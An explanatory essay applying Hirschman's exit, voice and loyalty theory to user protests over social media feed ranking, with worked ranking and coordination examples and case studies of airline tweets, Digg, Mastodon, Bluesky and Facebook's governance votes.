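# When Users Can Change How a Platform Ranks Their Feed: Exit, Voice and Loyalty

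## Exit, voice and loyalty, and how feeds are ranked

Social media services such as Facebook, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a stream of posts that software selects and puts in order. The company that runs the service sets the rules for that ordering and changes them often. Some changes annoy people enough that they complain in public, sign petitions or delete the app. The company occasionally backs down, but it usually keeps the change.

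The standard account of how customers push back against a firm comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a short book by the German-born economist Albert O. Hirschman about what happens when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Economists received it coolly, but scholars in other fields used it to study migration, trade unions, political parties and, later, online communities. Hirschman had fled several countries and fought in several armies. In *Effective Voice*, Frey and Schneider (2020) suggest that so many forced departures may have left him longing for an alternative to leaving.

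### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman's argument starts with a firm whose product has got worse, through carelessness or bad luck, and whose managers could fix it if they knew. Some customers stop buying, which he called exit. Others complain to the managers, or to someone with authority over them, which he called voice. Voice ranges from faint grumbling to organised protest. Either response can lead the firm to improve, though they reach its managers in different ways.

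When customers exit, managers see a drop in revenue. Exit is easy for customers who have a decent substitute, and they don't have to argue with anyone. But it gives managers almost no information. Managers who see sales fall by a tenth still have to work out which of their recent decisions caused it. Voice takes more effort and may achieve nothing, but customers who complain usually say what is wrong.

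Exit works only if some customers leave and others stay. Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers and needs 850 to cover its costs. If all 1,000 notice a decline in quality and leave at once, the firm fails before anyone finds the problem. If nobody notices, revenue holds steady and managers have no reason to look for one. If 100 leave, the loss is large enough to alarm managers, and the remaining 900 cover the firm's costs while it fixes the problem. Hirschman concluded that a firm needs a mix of alert customers to warn it of a problem and inert ones to keep it in business while it responds. A social media company with hundreds of millions of habitual users has a great deal of time to respond.

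Exit can also fail because rival firms are getting worse too. Each firm loses unhappy customers but gains those leaving its rival, so managers at both see steady sales.

Hirschman's less obvious claim was that easy exit can weaken voice. A price rise first drives away customers who barely thought the product worth buying, but a fall in quality may first drive away those who valued it most, because they mind the decline most and will pay extra for something better. These customers would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was a publicly funded school in decline. The parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have told it what was wrong. Because its funding is public, it has no financial reason to change, and it stays as it is. He had seen something similar in Nigeria, where the state railway lost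 cargo to trucks for years without improving, because the shippers with most to complain about had already left and public money covered the losses.

This led Hirschman to the odd conclusion that a complete monopoly might sometimes serve people better than a dominant firm with a small competitor. The argument concerns a lazy monopolist that prefers a quiet life to maximum profit, rather than the more familiar kind that exploits customers who cannot leave. A small competitor suits the lazy firm because the most demanding customers take their complaints there, while the undemanding majority stays. Under a complete monopoly, the critics would have to stay too, and voice would be their only outlet.

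Loyalty is Hirschman's name for the attachment that keeps a dissatisfied customer from leaving straight away. In his words, it "holds exit at bay and activates voice". A loyal customer stays for a while and tries to get the product fixed, partly out of affection and partly in the belief that someone will listen. People grow more attached to an organisation when they think they can influence it, but eventually stop trying if they find they can't. Loyalty also needs a limit, because a customer who would never leave can't threaten to. Complaint therefore works best when the customer could leave but would rather not.

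Later critics of the theory pointed out that loyal people sometimes keep quiet, and that protest takes organisation, which each person is tempted to leave to others. They also noted that exit can strengthen voice rather than weaken it. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country prompted those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Hirschman accepted this point in a 1993 article. The theory therefore identifies the forces at work in a dispute between a firm and its customers, but which one is stronger depends on the facts of the case.

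### A test with delayed flights

Researchers can check one prediction, about whether customers complain more or less to a firm that dominates its market. For decades they had little evidence, because most complaints went by letter or telephone and firms kept them private. Twitter made many of them public. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, the economists Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) compared 4 million tweets to or about US airlines with the airlines' punctuality.

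Airlines suit the purpose well. A delay is a clear lapse in quality, it varies from day to day, and the same airline can be dominant in one city and a minor presence in another. The basic unit of the study is one airline in one city on one day. In simplified form, the researchers estimated an equation like this:

tweets = a + b × delays + c × (delays × the airline's share of flights in the city) + controls

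The number b measures how many extra tweets come with worse delays, and c measures whether that response grows with the airline's share of local flights. Both were positive, meaning that people tweeted more when delays were worse, and the increase was larger where the airline ran a large share of the flights.

Gans and colleagues explained the complaints in those cities as part of an unwritten bargain, rather than as the only option for passengers with nowhere else to go. The customer agrees to complain before leaving, and the firm agrees to do something about it. No court enforces this bargain, so the firm keeps its side only if the customer's future business is worth more than the remedy. In an invented example, a delayed passenger wants a $60 voucher. In a city with several competing airlines, fares are low and this passenger brings in $40 of profit over the next year, so the airline does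 better to let the passenger go. In a city that the airline dominates, the same passenger brings in $200, so the airline does better to give the voucher. Passengers who understand this will complain where they can expect a remedy. Gans explained in a Digitopoly blog post for general readers, *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (2017), that customers of a dominant firm can still leave, and that the firm loses more when they do.

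If a customer could not leave, the firm would risk nothing by ignoring the complaint, however profitable the customer. The bargain therefore works only when the firm earns a lot from each customer and the customer could plausibly leave. A company may earn a lot from its customers even if they have no plausible way to leave.

Airlines' replies to the tweets help to separate the two explanations, because customers who were merely trapped would give an airline no special reason to answer. Digitopoly reported that responsiveness, like complaints, rose with market concentration. In *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman found that airlines answered only 21.4 percent of about 3.5 million tweets overall, and 35.7 percent of the 2 million sent to an airline's own Twitter handle. Those two figures imply that airlines answered only about 1 in 100 of the tweets that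 mentioned them without addressing them.

However, a reply is not a remedy. A discussant of an early version of the study noted, in slides on the website of the FTC (2016), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, that the study explains what causes voice but does not establish whether voice disciplines the firm or takes the place of exit. The discussant also wondered whether some of the tweets were ordinary customer-service requests from people who would otherwise have queued at a desk or rung a helpline. That is a fair objection, and it matters more for feeds than for flights, because an airline can rebook one angry passenger without changing its timetable. Someone who dislikes how a service ranks posts is usually asking for a change that affects millions of other people.

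Telephone service provides a second test. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo modelled the choice between complaining, switching and staying. They showed that theory alone cannot determine whether complaints rise or fall with competition, because new rivals reduce complaints by giving unhappy customers somewhere to go, but may also change how much a firm gains by answering the complaints that remain. Beard and colleagues then found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture in data on local telephone service. Together, the two studies provide good evidence that market structure affects how much people complain, but much less evidence about whether complaining changes what a firm does.

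### How a platform differs from an airline

Hirschman had in mind firms with paying customers. Frey and Schneider point out that a person may use a social media service for years without paying anything, while advertisers pay the company for that person's attention. This weakens the link between exit and revenue. A user who leaves one group in disgust but stays on the service may even help the company, which learns more about that user's tastes and can sell more accurate advertising. The company is hurt only if users give it less attention, and angry users may not do so.

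The market is also structured differently online. Hirschman assumed that firms were plentiful and that clubs and associations were scarce. Frey and Schneider observe that online it is closer to the reverse, since anyone can start a group in minutes but a handful of companies own the platforms where groups meet. Users can leave a group by pressing a button, but if they leave the platform, they also leave everyone on it.

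Voice also takes very little effort now. In 1970 a consumer campaign needed letters, a boycott or a well-known activist, and now a single post can reach millions of people. But this ease makes complaints harder to interpret, a problem Hirschman had less reason to consider. A letter-writing campaign showed managers that its members cared enough to write letters, while ten thousand angry posts took only a few seconds each.

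Frey and Schneider add a distinction between affective voice, such as a debate, which tries to move or persuade whoever holds power, and effective voice, such as a vote, which has a binding result under known rules. Commercial platforms offer plenty of affective voice but very little effective voice, so almost every protest about a feed is a request that the company decides how to handle.

### How a feed is ranked

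Users are usually protesting about the calculation that decides which posts they see. The service has to choose because there are far more posts each day than a person could read. Companies differ in the details, but a typical system does four things when someone opens the app.

1. It gathers candidates, often hundreds or thousands of posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. Others are recommended content, meaning posts from accounts the person has not chosen to follow, which Facebook's owner Meta calls "unconnected content".
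2. It predicts what the person would do with each candidate. A machine-learning model, trained on records of past behaviour, estimates the probability of a like, a comment, a share, a full viewing of a video, a tap on "hide" and so on.
3. It turns the predictions into one score. Each action has a weight, a number that the company picks to reflect how much it wants that action. The system multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. Unwelcome actions such as hiding a post can have negative weights.
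4. It sorts the posts by score and tidies up the list, for instance by spacing out posts from the same account and slotting in advertisements.

With p for a probability and w for a weight, the score of a post is:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

In an invented example, a user can like or comment on two posts, a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's provocative opinion about parking. The model predicts that the user is more likely to like the photo than the opinion, and more likely to comment on the opinion than the photo. The company keeps the weight of a like at 1 and raises the weight of a comment from 2 to 5.

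| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score when a comment counts 2 | Score when a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Stranger's opinion | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Under the old comment weight, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.24 to the opinion's 0.20. Under the new weight, the opinion ranks first, by 0.38 to 0.30. The two posts tie when the weight is exactly 3, and any higher weight puts the stranger's opinion first. Only the weight has changed, while the posts, the user's habits and the model's predictions are the same.

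The user sees none of this. Someone who finds an argument about parking where a friend's photo used to be cannot tell whether the company changed a weight, let in more recommended content or retrained the model, or whether the friend has been posting less. This removes some of the advantage that Hirschman claimed for voice, because users complaining about a feed, unlike passengers complaining about a flight, can usually describe only a symptom, which only the company's engineers can trace to its cause.

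A feed's ranking design is the set of choices that decide which posts appear and in what order. It includes the sources of candidate posts, the signals the model uses, the weights, and the defaults for people who never open the settings. A company that wants to appease its users can adjust any of these. In the example, it could return the comment weight to 2. It could also keep the weight at 5 and subtract 0.10 from every post by an unfollowed account, which lowers the stranger's score to 0.28 and restores the photo to the top. A third option is to offer that subtraction as a setting that is off by default. A fourth is to add a separate tab that ignores scores and lists posts from followed accounts by time. The company could announce that it had listened after making any of these changes, but they would have very different effects on what most people see.

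### How companies measure the result

Companies judge a ranking change mainly by engagement metrics, such as time spent, visits, likes and shares. These metrics measure what people did but not how they felt about it. For example, ten minutes in an infuriating thread adds as much to time spent as ten minutes looking at a friend's photographs.

A change in a metric is weak evidence that a new feature caused it, because usage also changes with school holidays, elections and football tournaments. To isolate the effect of a feature, companies run holdout tests, in which they withhold the feature from a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. Suppose a company gives a new ranking to 99 percent of its users and keeps the old one for the remaining 1 percent. A month later, the holdout group averages 30.0 minutes a day and the rest average 30.9. Because the split was random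 and the same outside events affected both groups, the company can credit the new ranking with the extra 0.9 minutes, a rise of 3 percent, if the groups are large enough to rule out a fluke.

The method is strong but has limits. People in the holdout group still follow people outside it, so if the new ranking changes what those others post, it also affects the holdout group and skews the comparison. A month-long test will miss resentment that takes a year to drive people away. An average can also hide the loss of the users who matter most. If 98 of every 100 users spend a little longer on the app while the two who wrote most of the interesting posts quit, average time spent may well rise for a while.

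In Hirschman's terms, a holdout test is very good at detecting exit. Managers in 1970 waited for the sales figures and then guessed at the cause. A platform can see within days that people are using the product less, and can often tell which change caused it. No comparable test exists for voice, so when users protest loudly but scroll as much as ever, their measured usage is evidence against their complaints.

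### Five questions to ask about a protest

Hirschman's theory and the mechanics of ranking together suggest five questions about any dispute over a feed, starting with the users' position and ending with the company's response.

1. Can users leave? A complaint has force when departure is a real possibility. Network-effect lock-in, the difficulty of leaving a platform alone when its value depends on others who stay, can remove that possibility even where signing up elsewhere is free.
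2. Who is complaining? Hirschman's alert customers were valuable because they noticed the decline early. On a platform some of them also produce the posts, or do the unpaid work, that keeps everyone else there.
3. What do rivals offer? A good alternative makes the threat to leave believable. It also allows partial exit, in which people keep the account but move time or posts to another app. A rival that attracts only the loudest critics may do the company a favour.
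4. What do usage data show? The managers will compare the protest with their engagement metrics, and with a holdout test if they have one. Complaints that coincide with a measurable drop in use are much harder to dismiss.
5. Will the concession last? A concession is anything the platform grants after a protest: a withdrawal, a pause, a new setting, a changed default or a binding rule. A company can end a pause without announcing it, or move a setting to a menu that few people open. Breaking a binding rule is harder to do quietly.

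## Can users leave? Network effects and the cost of going alone

A threat to leave a platform is credible only if the users making it would be better off leaving. Network effects lock users in, so whether leaving is worthwhile depends on who goes with them.

### A worked example

Suppose each user of a platform values their contacts there at 10. A rival offers a feed that each user values at 5 more than the current one. Switching means setting up a profile and learning a new app, which each user counts as a loss of 2. A user who leaves alone also loses their contacts, so they lose 12 and gain 5, a net loss of 7. If everyone moves together, they keep their contacts, so each user loses 2 and gains 5, a net gain of 3. No user therefore has a reason to go first, even though all of them would be better off if everyone moved.

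Now suppose that a fraction f of a user's contacts has already moved. Staying is worth 10 × (1 − f), the value of the contacts who remain. Moving is worth 10 × f for the contacts who have gone, plus 5 for the better feed, minus 2 for the trouble. Moving is therefore better when

10f + 3 > 10 − 10f

which simplifies to 20f > 7, or f > 0.35. Once more than 35 percent of a user's contacts have left, it pays to follow them.

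| Share of contacts already gone | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 8 | 5 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 0 | 13 |

In general, if contacts are worth v, the rival is better by q and the inconvenience of moving is c, a user will leave once the share of contacts who have left exceeds (v − q + c) ÷ 2v. If the rival were better by 8, only 20 percent of contacts would have to leave first. If instead contacts were worth only 2, the user would leave alone, because the net gain of 3 from the better feed would exceed the loss of contacts. A service where people mostly read strangers is therefore easier to leave than one where they talk to friends.

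The threshold applies to a user's own contacts, not the whole membership. A group of fifty researchers who mostly read one another can cross it with little effect on a platform that has hundreds of millions of users. People also differ more than in the example, and those with few contacts to lose, or a strong dislike of the new feed, will leave first.

### Keeping both accounts

The example has so far assumed that users choose one service, but most people can multi-home, meaning that they use several competing platforms at once. Suppose a user keeps the old account, opens one on the rival and divides the time evenly between them. This user keeps the full 10 from reaching every contact, gains 2.5 from half the benefit of the better feed, and loses 2 by joining the rival. The total is 10.5, which is better than staying put even if nobody else has moved. For anyone who expects to spend more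 than 40 percent of their time on the rival, the threshold for trying it has fallen from 35 percent to zero.

Closing the old account is harder to justify. The user has already spent the 2, so having both accounts is now worth 12.5. Keeping only the rival is worth 5 plus 10 times the share of contacts on it, which exceeds 12.5 only when that share is above 75 percent. In this example, multi-homing makes partial exit easy and complete exit much rarer. The company can reasonably doubt users in this position who threaten to delete their accounts, though a threat to spend half their time elsewhere is more believable.

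### The exit, voice and loyalty game

A company may believe users' threat to leave and still decide to accept losing them. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) reformulates Hirschman's theory as a general model of political situations. Political scientists usually present the model as a game between a citizen and a government, but a group of users and a platform company can fill the same roles.

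The game starts just after the company has made a change that takes something worth 1 from the users and gives it to the company. The users can exit, keep quiet or use voice, which costs them c. If they use voice, the company either reverses the change or ignores them, and if it ignores them they decide whether to exit or stay. E stands for what exit is worth to the users, compared with staying and putting up with the change. L stands for what their continued presence is worth to the company. (The L is for loyalty, which in this game means only staying, without the attachment that Hirschman had in mind.)

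| What happens | Users get | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Users exit at once | E | 1 |
| Users stay and keep quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
| Users complain and the company reverses the change | 1 − c | L |
| Users complain, the company ignores them and they exit | E − c | 1 |
| Users complain, the company ignores them and they stay | −c | 1 + L |

We can solve the game by starting from the last decision. Users whom the company has ignored have already spent c, so they leave if E is above zero and stay if it is below. If E is below zero, the company gets 1 + L by ignoring the complaint and only L by giving way, so it ignores the complaint however valuable the users are. If E is above zero, the company gets 1 by ignoring the complaint and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1.

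A company therefore responds only when the users are worth more to it than the change and their threat to leave is believable. Suppose L is 3, c is 0.2 and E is 0.4. The company gets 3 if it reverses the change and 1 if it ignores the complaint, so it reverses the change. The users get 0.8, which is more than the 0.4 they would get by leaving without complaining. If E falls to −0.7, the users would stay anyway, so the company gets 4 by ignoring the complaint and keeps the change, even though the users are worth as much to it as before.

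The game treats the users as a single player who can leave all at once. This assumes away the problem in the coordination example, where E is negative for one person leaving alone but positive for the whole group leaving together. To judge a real threat, an observer should therefore check whether people can leave together: whether the protesters' contacts already have accounts on the rival, whether the organisers have named one destination and a date, and whether anyone has begun to post there. On the company's side, the observer should compare the attention it would lose with the extra attention or revenue that the change brings in.

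One objection to the condition about exit is that people who cannot leave may still be able to hurt a company by organising. They also have more reason to organise, as Hirschman argued about complete monopolies. The game leaves out this possibility because complaining does the company no harm in it. The omission matters on services where users control something the company needs, such as Reddit, where volunteer moderators can close their forums.

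### Why visible protests are a biased sample

If both sides know the values of E, L and c, the game never produces a protest. A company that knows it would have to reverse a change does not make it, and users who know the company would ignore them do not complain. Protests happen when the company does not know whether its users can leave, or when the users do not know how little the company depends on them.

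Any list of protests omits users so powerful that the company never tried the change, and users so weak that they never complained. The share of protests that succeed could therefore overstate or understate users' power. Complaining also takes little effort, so people do it even with very little hope of a result, which distorts the share further.

One way to find evidence of user power is to look for changes that companies planned and then dropped, as Steinsson (2025) does in *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms*. Steinsson found an example in court documents. In 2011, Facebook shelved a plan to stop people removing their own tags from photos because Google was about to launch a competitor. Outsiders seldom learn of such decisions unless a lawsuit reveals a company's internal emails.

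### Social media as a collective trap

The coordination example assumes that people stay because they value their contacts. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether some people would instead prefer that a platform did not exist, and stay on it only because everyone else is there.

They recruited US college students in the summer of 2023 and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told participants that a computer would generate the offer. Someone whose minimum was below the offer would receive the full offer, and someone who asked for more would keep the account and get nothing. A student who exaggerated could therefore miss a good offer but could not raise the payment.

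Each student answered in three situations. In the first, the student would quit the app alone. In the second, the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at the same university to quit for money. In the third, the student chose whether all participants, including the student, would quit or keep using the app, and could ask for a payment or give one up to have everyone quit.

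| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the final sample | 371 | 235 |
| Average payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted when the others had been asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum users would give up for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would give up money for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average student on TikTok wanted $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, yet valued the app at −$24 compared with a world in which nobody used it. Being the only one without TikTok must therefore have felt like a loss of about $79 over four weeks. The same calculation for Instagram gives $53. When asked why they still used the apps, users most often cited fear of missing out.

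In the coordination example, nobody wants to go back once everyone has moved to the better service. The students' answers suggest that a mass exit from TikTok would be less stable. Even with the others asked to quit, the average student wanted $39 to give up the app, so many would be tempted to return once their friends had gone. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by breaking an agreement that everyone wants kept. A company facing a mass pledge to quit could expect some signers to come back.

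The method has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. The final samples were mostly women. The mass deactivation never took place. It depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, but the recruitment company's panel covered on average about 7 percent of undergraduates at the colleges in the sample. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of success at 45 percent. The researchers did not lie outright, but they concede that their wording may have come close to deception.

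Another objection is that students could state a negative value when deciding for everyone but not when quitting alone, since anyone can delete an app for free. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by assuming that every student who asked for no payment to quit alone would really have paid $210 to do so. The average value of keeping an account was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also ran the experiment with map apps, which students have less reason to fear missing out on, and the value stayed well above zero even when everyone would quit. This makes it less likely that the method itself produced the negative values.

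The TikTok result is the stronger of the two, but a simpler question reversed the order. When asked, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said they would rather live in a world without the app. The median Instagram user also still valued the app at a positive $10 when deciding for everyone. The results support the conclusion that many students felt trapped, but not a precise estimate of how many. In its summary, the Hamilton Project (2026), a US economic policy group, also applies the finding only to the students in the experiment.

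Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that TikTok users would value other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if they left alone.

### Does users' power fall as a platform grows?

If people stay on a platform because they value their contacts there, a young platform should have a weaker hold than an old one. In the coordination example, users whose contacts are worth 2 leave without waiting for anybody. When contacts are worth 10, users wait for 35 percent of their contacts to leave first, and at 20 they wait for 42.5 percent.

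Steinsson builds a theory of platform politics on this idea. A new platform is fragile and has close competitors, so its managers give way when users revolt. As it grows, users find it harder to organise and have more to lose by leaving. Managers also pay more attention to advertisers, who can boycott the company, and to governments, which can regulate it. But if users win formal powers early, they can act together through the resulting institutions even when the platform is very large.

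Wikipedia is Steinsson's main example of the exception. In February 2002 an editor of the Spanish edition, worried that Wikipedia would carry advertising, copied the edition to a new site and persuaded most of the few Spanish editors to follow. Six months later the copy had about six times as many entries as the original. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, then promised that there would be no advertisements. Editors later gained their own dispute court and the habit of voting on rules, and in 2010 they used a vote to push Wales into giving up nearly all of his remaining powers. Two groups of conservatives who set up rival encyclopedias in 2006 won no concessions from Wikipedia. Wikipedia was already large by then, and few established editors joined them.

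In 2007, Facebook began showing people's online purchases to their friends. After protests, it withdrew the feature in less than a month. In 2009, it began letting users vote on some of its rules, but it abolished the votes in 2012, when it had a billion users and no serious competitor.

This is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it doesn't show which factor causes it. Steinsson chose four platforms (the others are Digg and Reddit) and claims only that revolts become less likely to succeed as platforms grow. Facebook grew older and larger over the same period that its rivals disappeared. The photo-tag decision suggests that rivals matter more than size, since Facebook was far larger in 2011 than in 2007 but became cautious again as soon as a competitor appeared. Wikipedia is also an unusual test because anyone may copy its articles, so the Spanish editors could take the product with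 them in a way that people leaving Facebook cannot take their friends.

### Digg in 2010

Digg shows what happens when a large platform's users can leave. On the website, founded in 2004, people submitted links and voted for the ones they liked, and the most popular links rose to the front page. Its most active members strongly influenced what everyone else saw. On 25 August 2010, the company launched a redesign, version 4, that let publishers submit their own articles automatically. In feed terminology, this changed the sources of candidate posts.

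According to Steinsson, Digg had shown a trial version to its top users, who criticised it strongly, and went ahead anyway. After the launch, users voted links to Reddit, a smaller, similar site, onto Digg's front page. This embarrassed the company and also let everyone who opened Digg see where the others were going, which made it much easier to leave together. The company refused to bring back the old version.

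Digg's traffic fell quickly. The Next Web's *Digg’s traffic is collapsing at home and abroad* (2010), published four weeks after the launch, already reported steep declines, based on figures from the measurement firm Hitwise. TechRadar's *UK Digg traffic 'down 34%' after redesign* put the drop at 34 percent in the UK and 26 percent in the US, using Hitwise's estimates. International Business Times (2011) reported that another firm, Compete, counted 8.1 million visitors in July and 5.3 million in November, a drop of 35 percent. Digg laid off more than a third of its staff in October 2010.

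It is less certain that the missing visitors went to Reddit. Hitwise found that Reddit's traffic had grown by only 2.6 percent in a month. Reddit's lead developer replied with company records showing that traffic had risen 24 percent since July, with most of the rise starting at the end of August. The Mary Sue, a culture site, published the records. But Reddit had been growing all year, from 250 million page views in January to 829 million in December, and the technology writer Frederic Lardinois argued that its success had little to do with Digg's troubles. Digg's version 4 was also full of bugs and sometimes offline, so some people may have left because the site did not work.

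Steinsson's visitor figures of 9.2 million for Reddit and 7.3 million for Digg probably describe May 2012, not May 2010 as he states, since the article he cites for them dates from July 2012. If so, they don't show that Reddit was already ahead three months before the redesign.

Digg led its field, but its users had more power than its size would suggest because they came mainly for links from strangers, and Reddit offered much the same thing. In the formula, v was small and the rival was nearly a full substitute. The users' exit badly damaged the company but did not bring back the old site, which fits Hirschman's view that exit can come too late to repair anything.

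### From Twitter to Mastodon and Bluesky

Twitter, now called X, is harder to leave because many people use it to reach an audience they have built over years. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and some users campaigned for a move to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers with no advertising. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) traced 19,919 people who gave a Mastodon address on their Twitter profile. About three-quarters of them had joined Mastodon in the four weeks around the sale.

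The researchers then compared how about 2,000 of these people tweeted in the month before and the month after they joined Mastodon. The share who tweeted was 98.5 percent before and 99.1 percent after, while their average output fell by about 5 percent, from 478 tweets a month to 452. They also failed to rebuild their old circles. Those who joined after the start of October 2022 had an average of 15.2 connections to others in the group on Twitter and 9.2 on Mastodon.

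These people kept tweeting even though they had announced their move in public and so were more committed than most. The study misses anyone who deleted their Twitter account straight away, because the researchers found their subjects through Twitter profiles. A month is also a short time to give up a habit.

Bluesky, which looks much more like the old Twitter, attracted far more people. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) reports that it grew from 3 million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to 25.9 million by that December. The best evidence on who moved comes from *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, by Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025, revised February 2026). They looked for Bluesky accounts belonging to 276,431 academics on Twitter and found that 18 percent had opened one by December 2024. Among those who had used Twitter since the start of 2024,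 27 percent had.

Quelle and colleagues found little sign that academics waited for several contacts to join Bluesky before following them, as a threshold model like the 35 percent example would predict. The chance that an academic would join roughly doubled within a day of one contact's move and returned to normal within a week. They classified 64 percent of the moves as fitting a pattern in which each contact who joins separately raises the chance of following. They attributed 32 percent to outside events such as the US election of November 2024, and only 4 percent looked like people waiting for a group. The classification relies on a model trained with simulated data, so the exact shares are uncertain.

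People who switch platforms at the same time may do so because they are alike, not because they influence each other. The researchers could test for this because a court order blocked Twitter throughout Brazil on 30 August 2024. The order did not apply to academics elsewhere, but those who followed several Brazilians then became more than 7 percent more likely to join Bluesky than those who followed none, so their contacts' departure had a modest influence on them.

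Quelle and colleagues attribute the absence of a threshold to multi-homing. Academics can open a Bluesky account without giving up anything on X, so they don't need to wait for colleagues to join. By early 2025, only 18.6 percent of those who had joined Bluesky no longer had an X account, compared with 11.5 percent of those who had not joined. Because the second group is much larger, about three-quarters of the X accounts that disappeared belonged to people with no matching Bluesky account.

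The figures end in early 2025, so they cannot show whether people with two accounts later settled on one. Academics are also unusual in having a public professional identity they can take from one site to another. Neither migration was a response to a change in ranking. A new owner, an election and a court order set off the largest waves, and a less dramatic complaint about a feed would probably prompt fewer people to move.

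Academics with more followers, more posts and a more central position on Twitter were more likely to open a Bluesky account, although they had the most to lose by leaving. Quelle and colleagues suggest that people with a large audience start a second one as insurance. X kept most of these accounts but now had to compete with Bluesky for the time and posts of some of its best-connected users.

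## Whose complaints count: ordinary users, moderators, creators and celebrities

X loses more when a widely read researcher stops posting than when a silent reader stops visiting, because other people come to the site for the researcher's posts. In the game between users and a company, the users were a single player whose presence was worth L to the company. On a real platform, L varies greatly between users, so a company deciding whether to give in will consider who is complaining and what they could withdraw.

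| Group | What they can withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Attention, which the company sells to advertisers | Millions of people have to act together |
| Volunteer moderators | Unpaid work and, on Reddit, access to the forums they run | The company can appoint other volunteers |
| Creators | Posts that other people come to see | Viewers may watch somebody else instead |
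| Celebrities | A very large audience and press coverage | They need the platform to reach that audience |

Creators are people who post for an audience, often as a job. Celebrities do this too, but journalists report their complaints wherever they make them.

Frey and Schneider use "effective voice" to mean a binding say, such as a vote, which is different from being able to withhold something. They don't count "like" and "mute" buttons, because these change what one person sees without changing the rules. They are more willing to count junior officials' deliberate delays in carrying out an order, an example from the legal scholar Heather Gerken. These officials have no vote on the policy, but it depends on them to carry it out. Reddit's moderators were once in much the same position.

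### Ordinary users: Facebook's votes

Ordinary users have the least leverage as individuals, so a binding vote would help them most. Facebook offered them one in 2009. Its new terms of service let it keep the data of people who closed their accounts. After protests, it withdrew the change and promised users a part in writing future rules. *A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes three stages.

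1. Facebook published a draft of the new rules.
2. Users had up to thirty days to comment. If more than 7,000 comments came in, the draft went to a vote.
3. Users had seven days to vote. The result was binding only if 30 percent of active users took part, meaning those who had logged on in the previous thirty days.

Facebook published twelve drafts under this system and held three votes. It put the first draft to a vote without a comment stage, and only two of the other eleven attracted enough comments to trigger a vote.

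| Vote | Votes cast | Users at the time | Turnout | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 665,654 | about 200 million | 0.3% | 74% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | more than 900 million | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 1.06 billion | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted them |

In the 2009 vote, users had to choose between two long policy documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that Facebook would honour the result even though turnout was far below the 30 percent threshold. Robertson later pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg wants to democratize Facebook* that this required no concession, because most voters had backed the rules the company already wanted. Facebook also said it would consider a lower threshold, according to ABC News' *Facebook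 To Adopt New Governing Documents*, but the threshold was still 30 percent three years later.

The June 2012 vote took place because the privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up a website that helped people reach the 7,000 comments needed to trigger it. In the vote, 297,883 people chose to keep the old rules, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. This time Facebook treated the result as advisory and adopted the new rules.

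In November 2012 Facebook proposed to end the votes. Schrage (2012) announced the outcome for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*. Although 589,141 people had voted to keep the existing rules, fewer than 1 percent of users had taken part, so the change would go ahead that day. A binding result would have needed about 318 million voters, some 475 times the total turnout.

Steinsson argues that the 30 percent rule ensured in practice that no vote would ever bind the company. The rule also counted everyone who didn't vote as accepting the company's plan. Even a much lower threshold would not have saved the system. Frey and Schneider cite Madrid, where the city council must consider any proposal that 1 percent of the population supports. In December 2012, 1 percent of Facebook's users was 10.6 million people, nearly sixteen times the number who voted.

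Facebook and its critics disagree about why so few people voted. Schrage wrote that the company had made substantial efforts to tell users about the vote through emails and their news feeds. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments that users posted around the final vote and found many complaints about poor notice. Some people found the company's message after the vote had closed, in a spam folder or a little-used Facebook inbox. The researchers also note that Facebook had raised turnout in the 2010 US congressional elections, in an experiment on 61 million users, with messages showing that friends had voted, but did not use that method for its own votes.

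The comments are weak evidence about the hundreds of millions who ignored the vote, because they came from people who cared enough to write. Many commenters also misunderstood the issue and pasted in legal declarations forbidding Facebook to use their data, which had no effect on the company's rights. Better notice would have raised turnout, but it is very unlikely that 318 million people would have voted on a long document they could only accept or reject as a whole.

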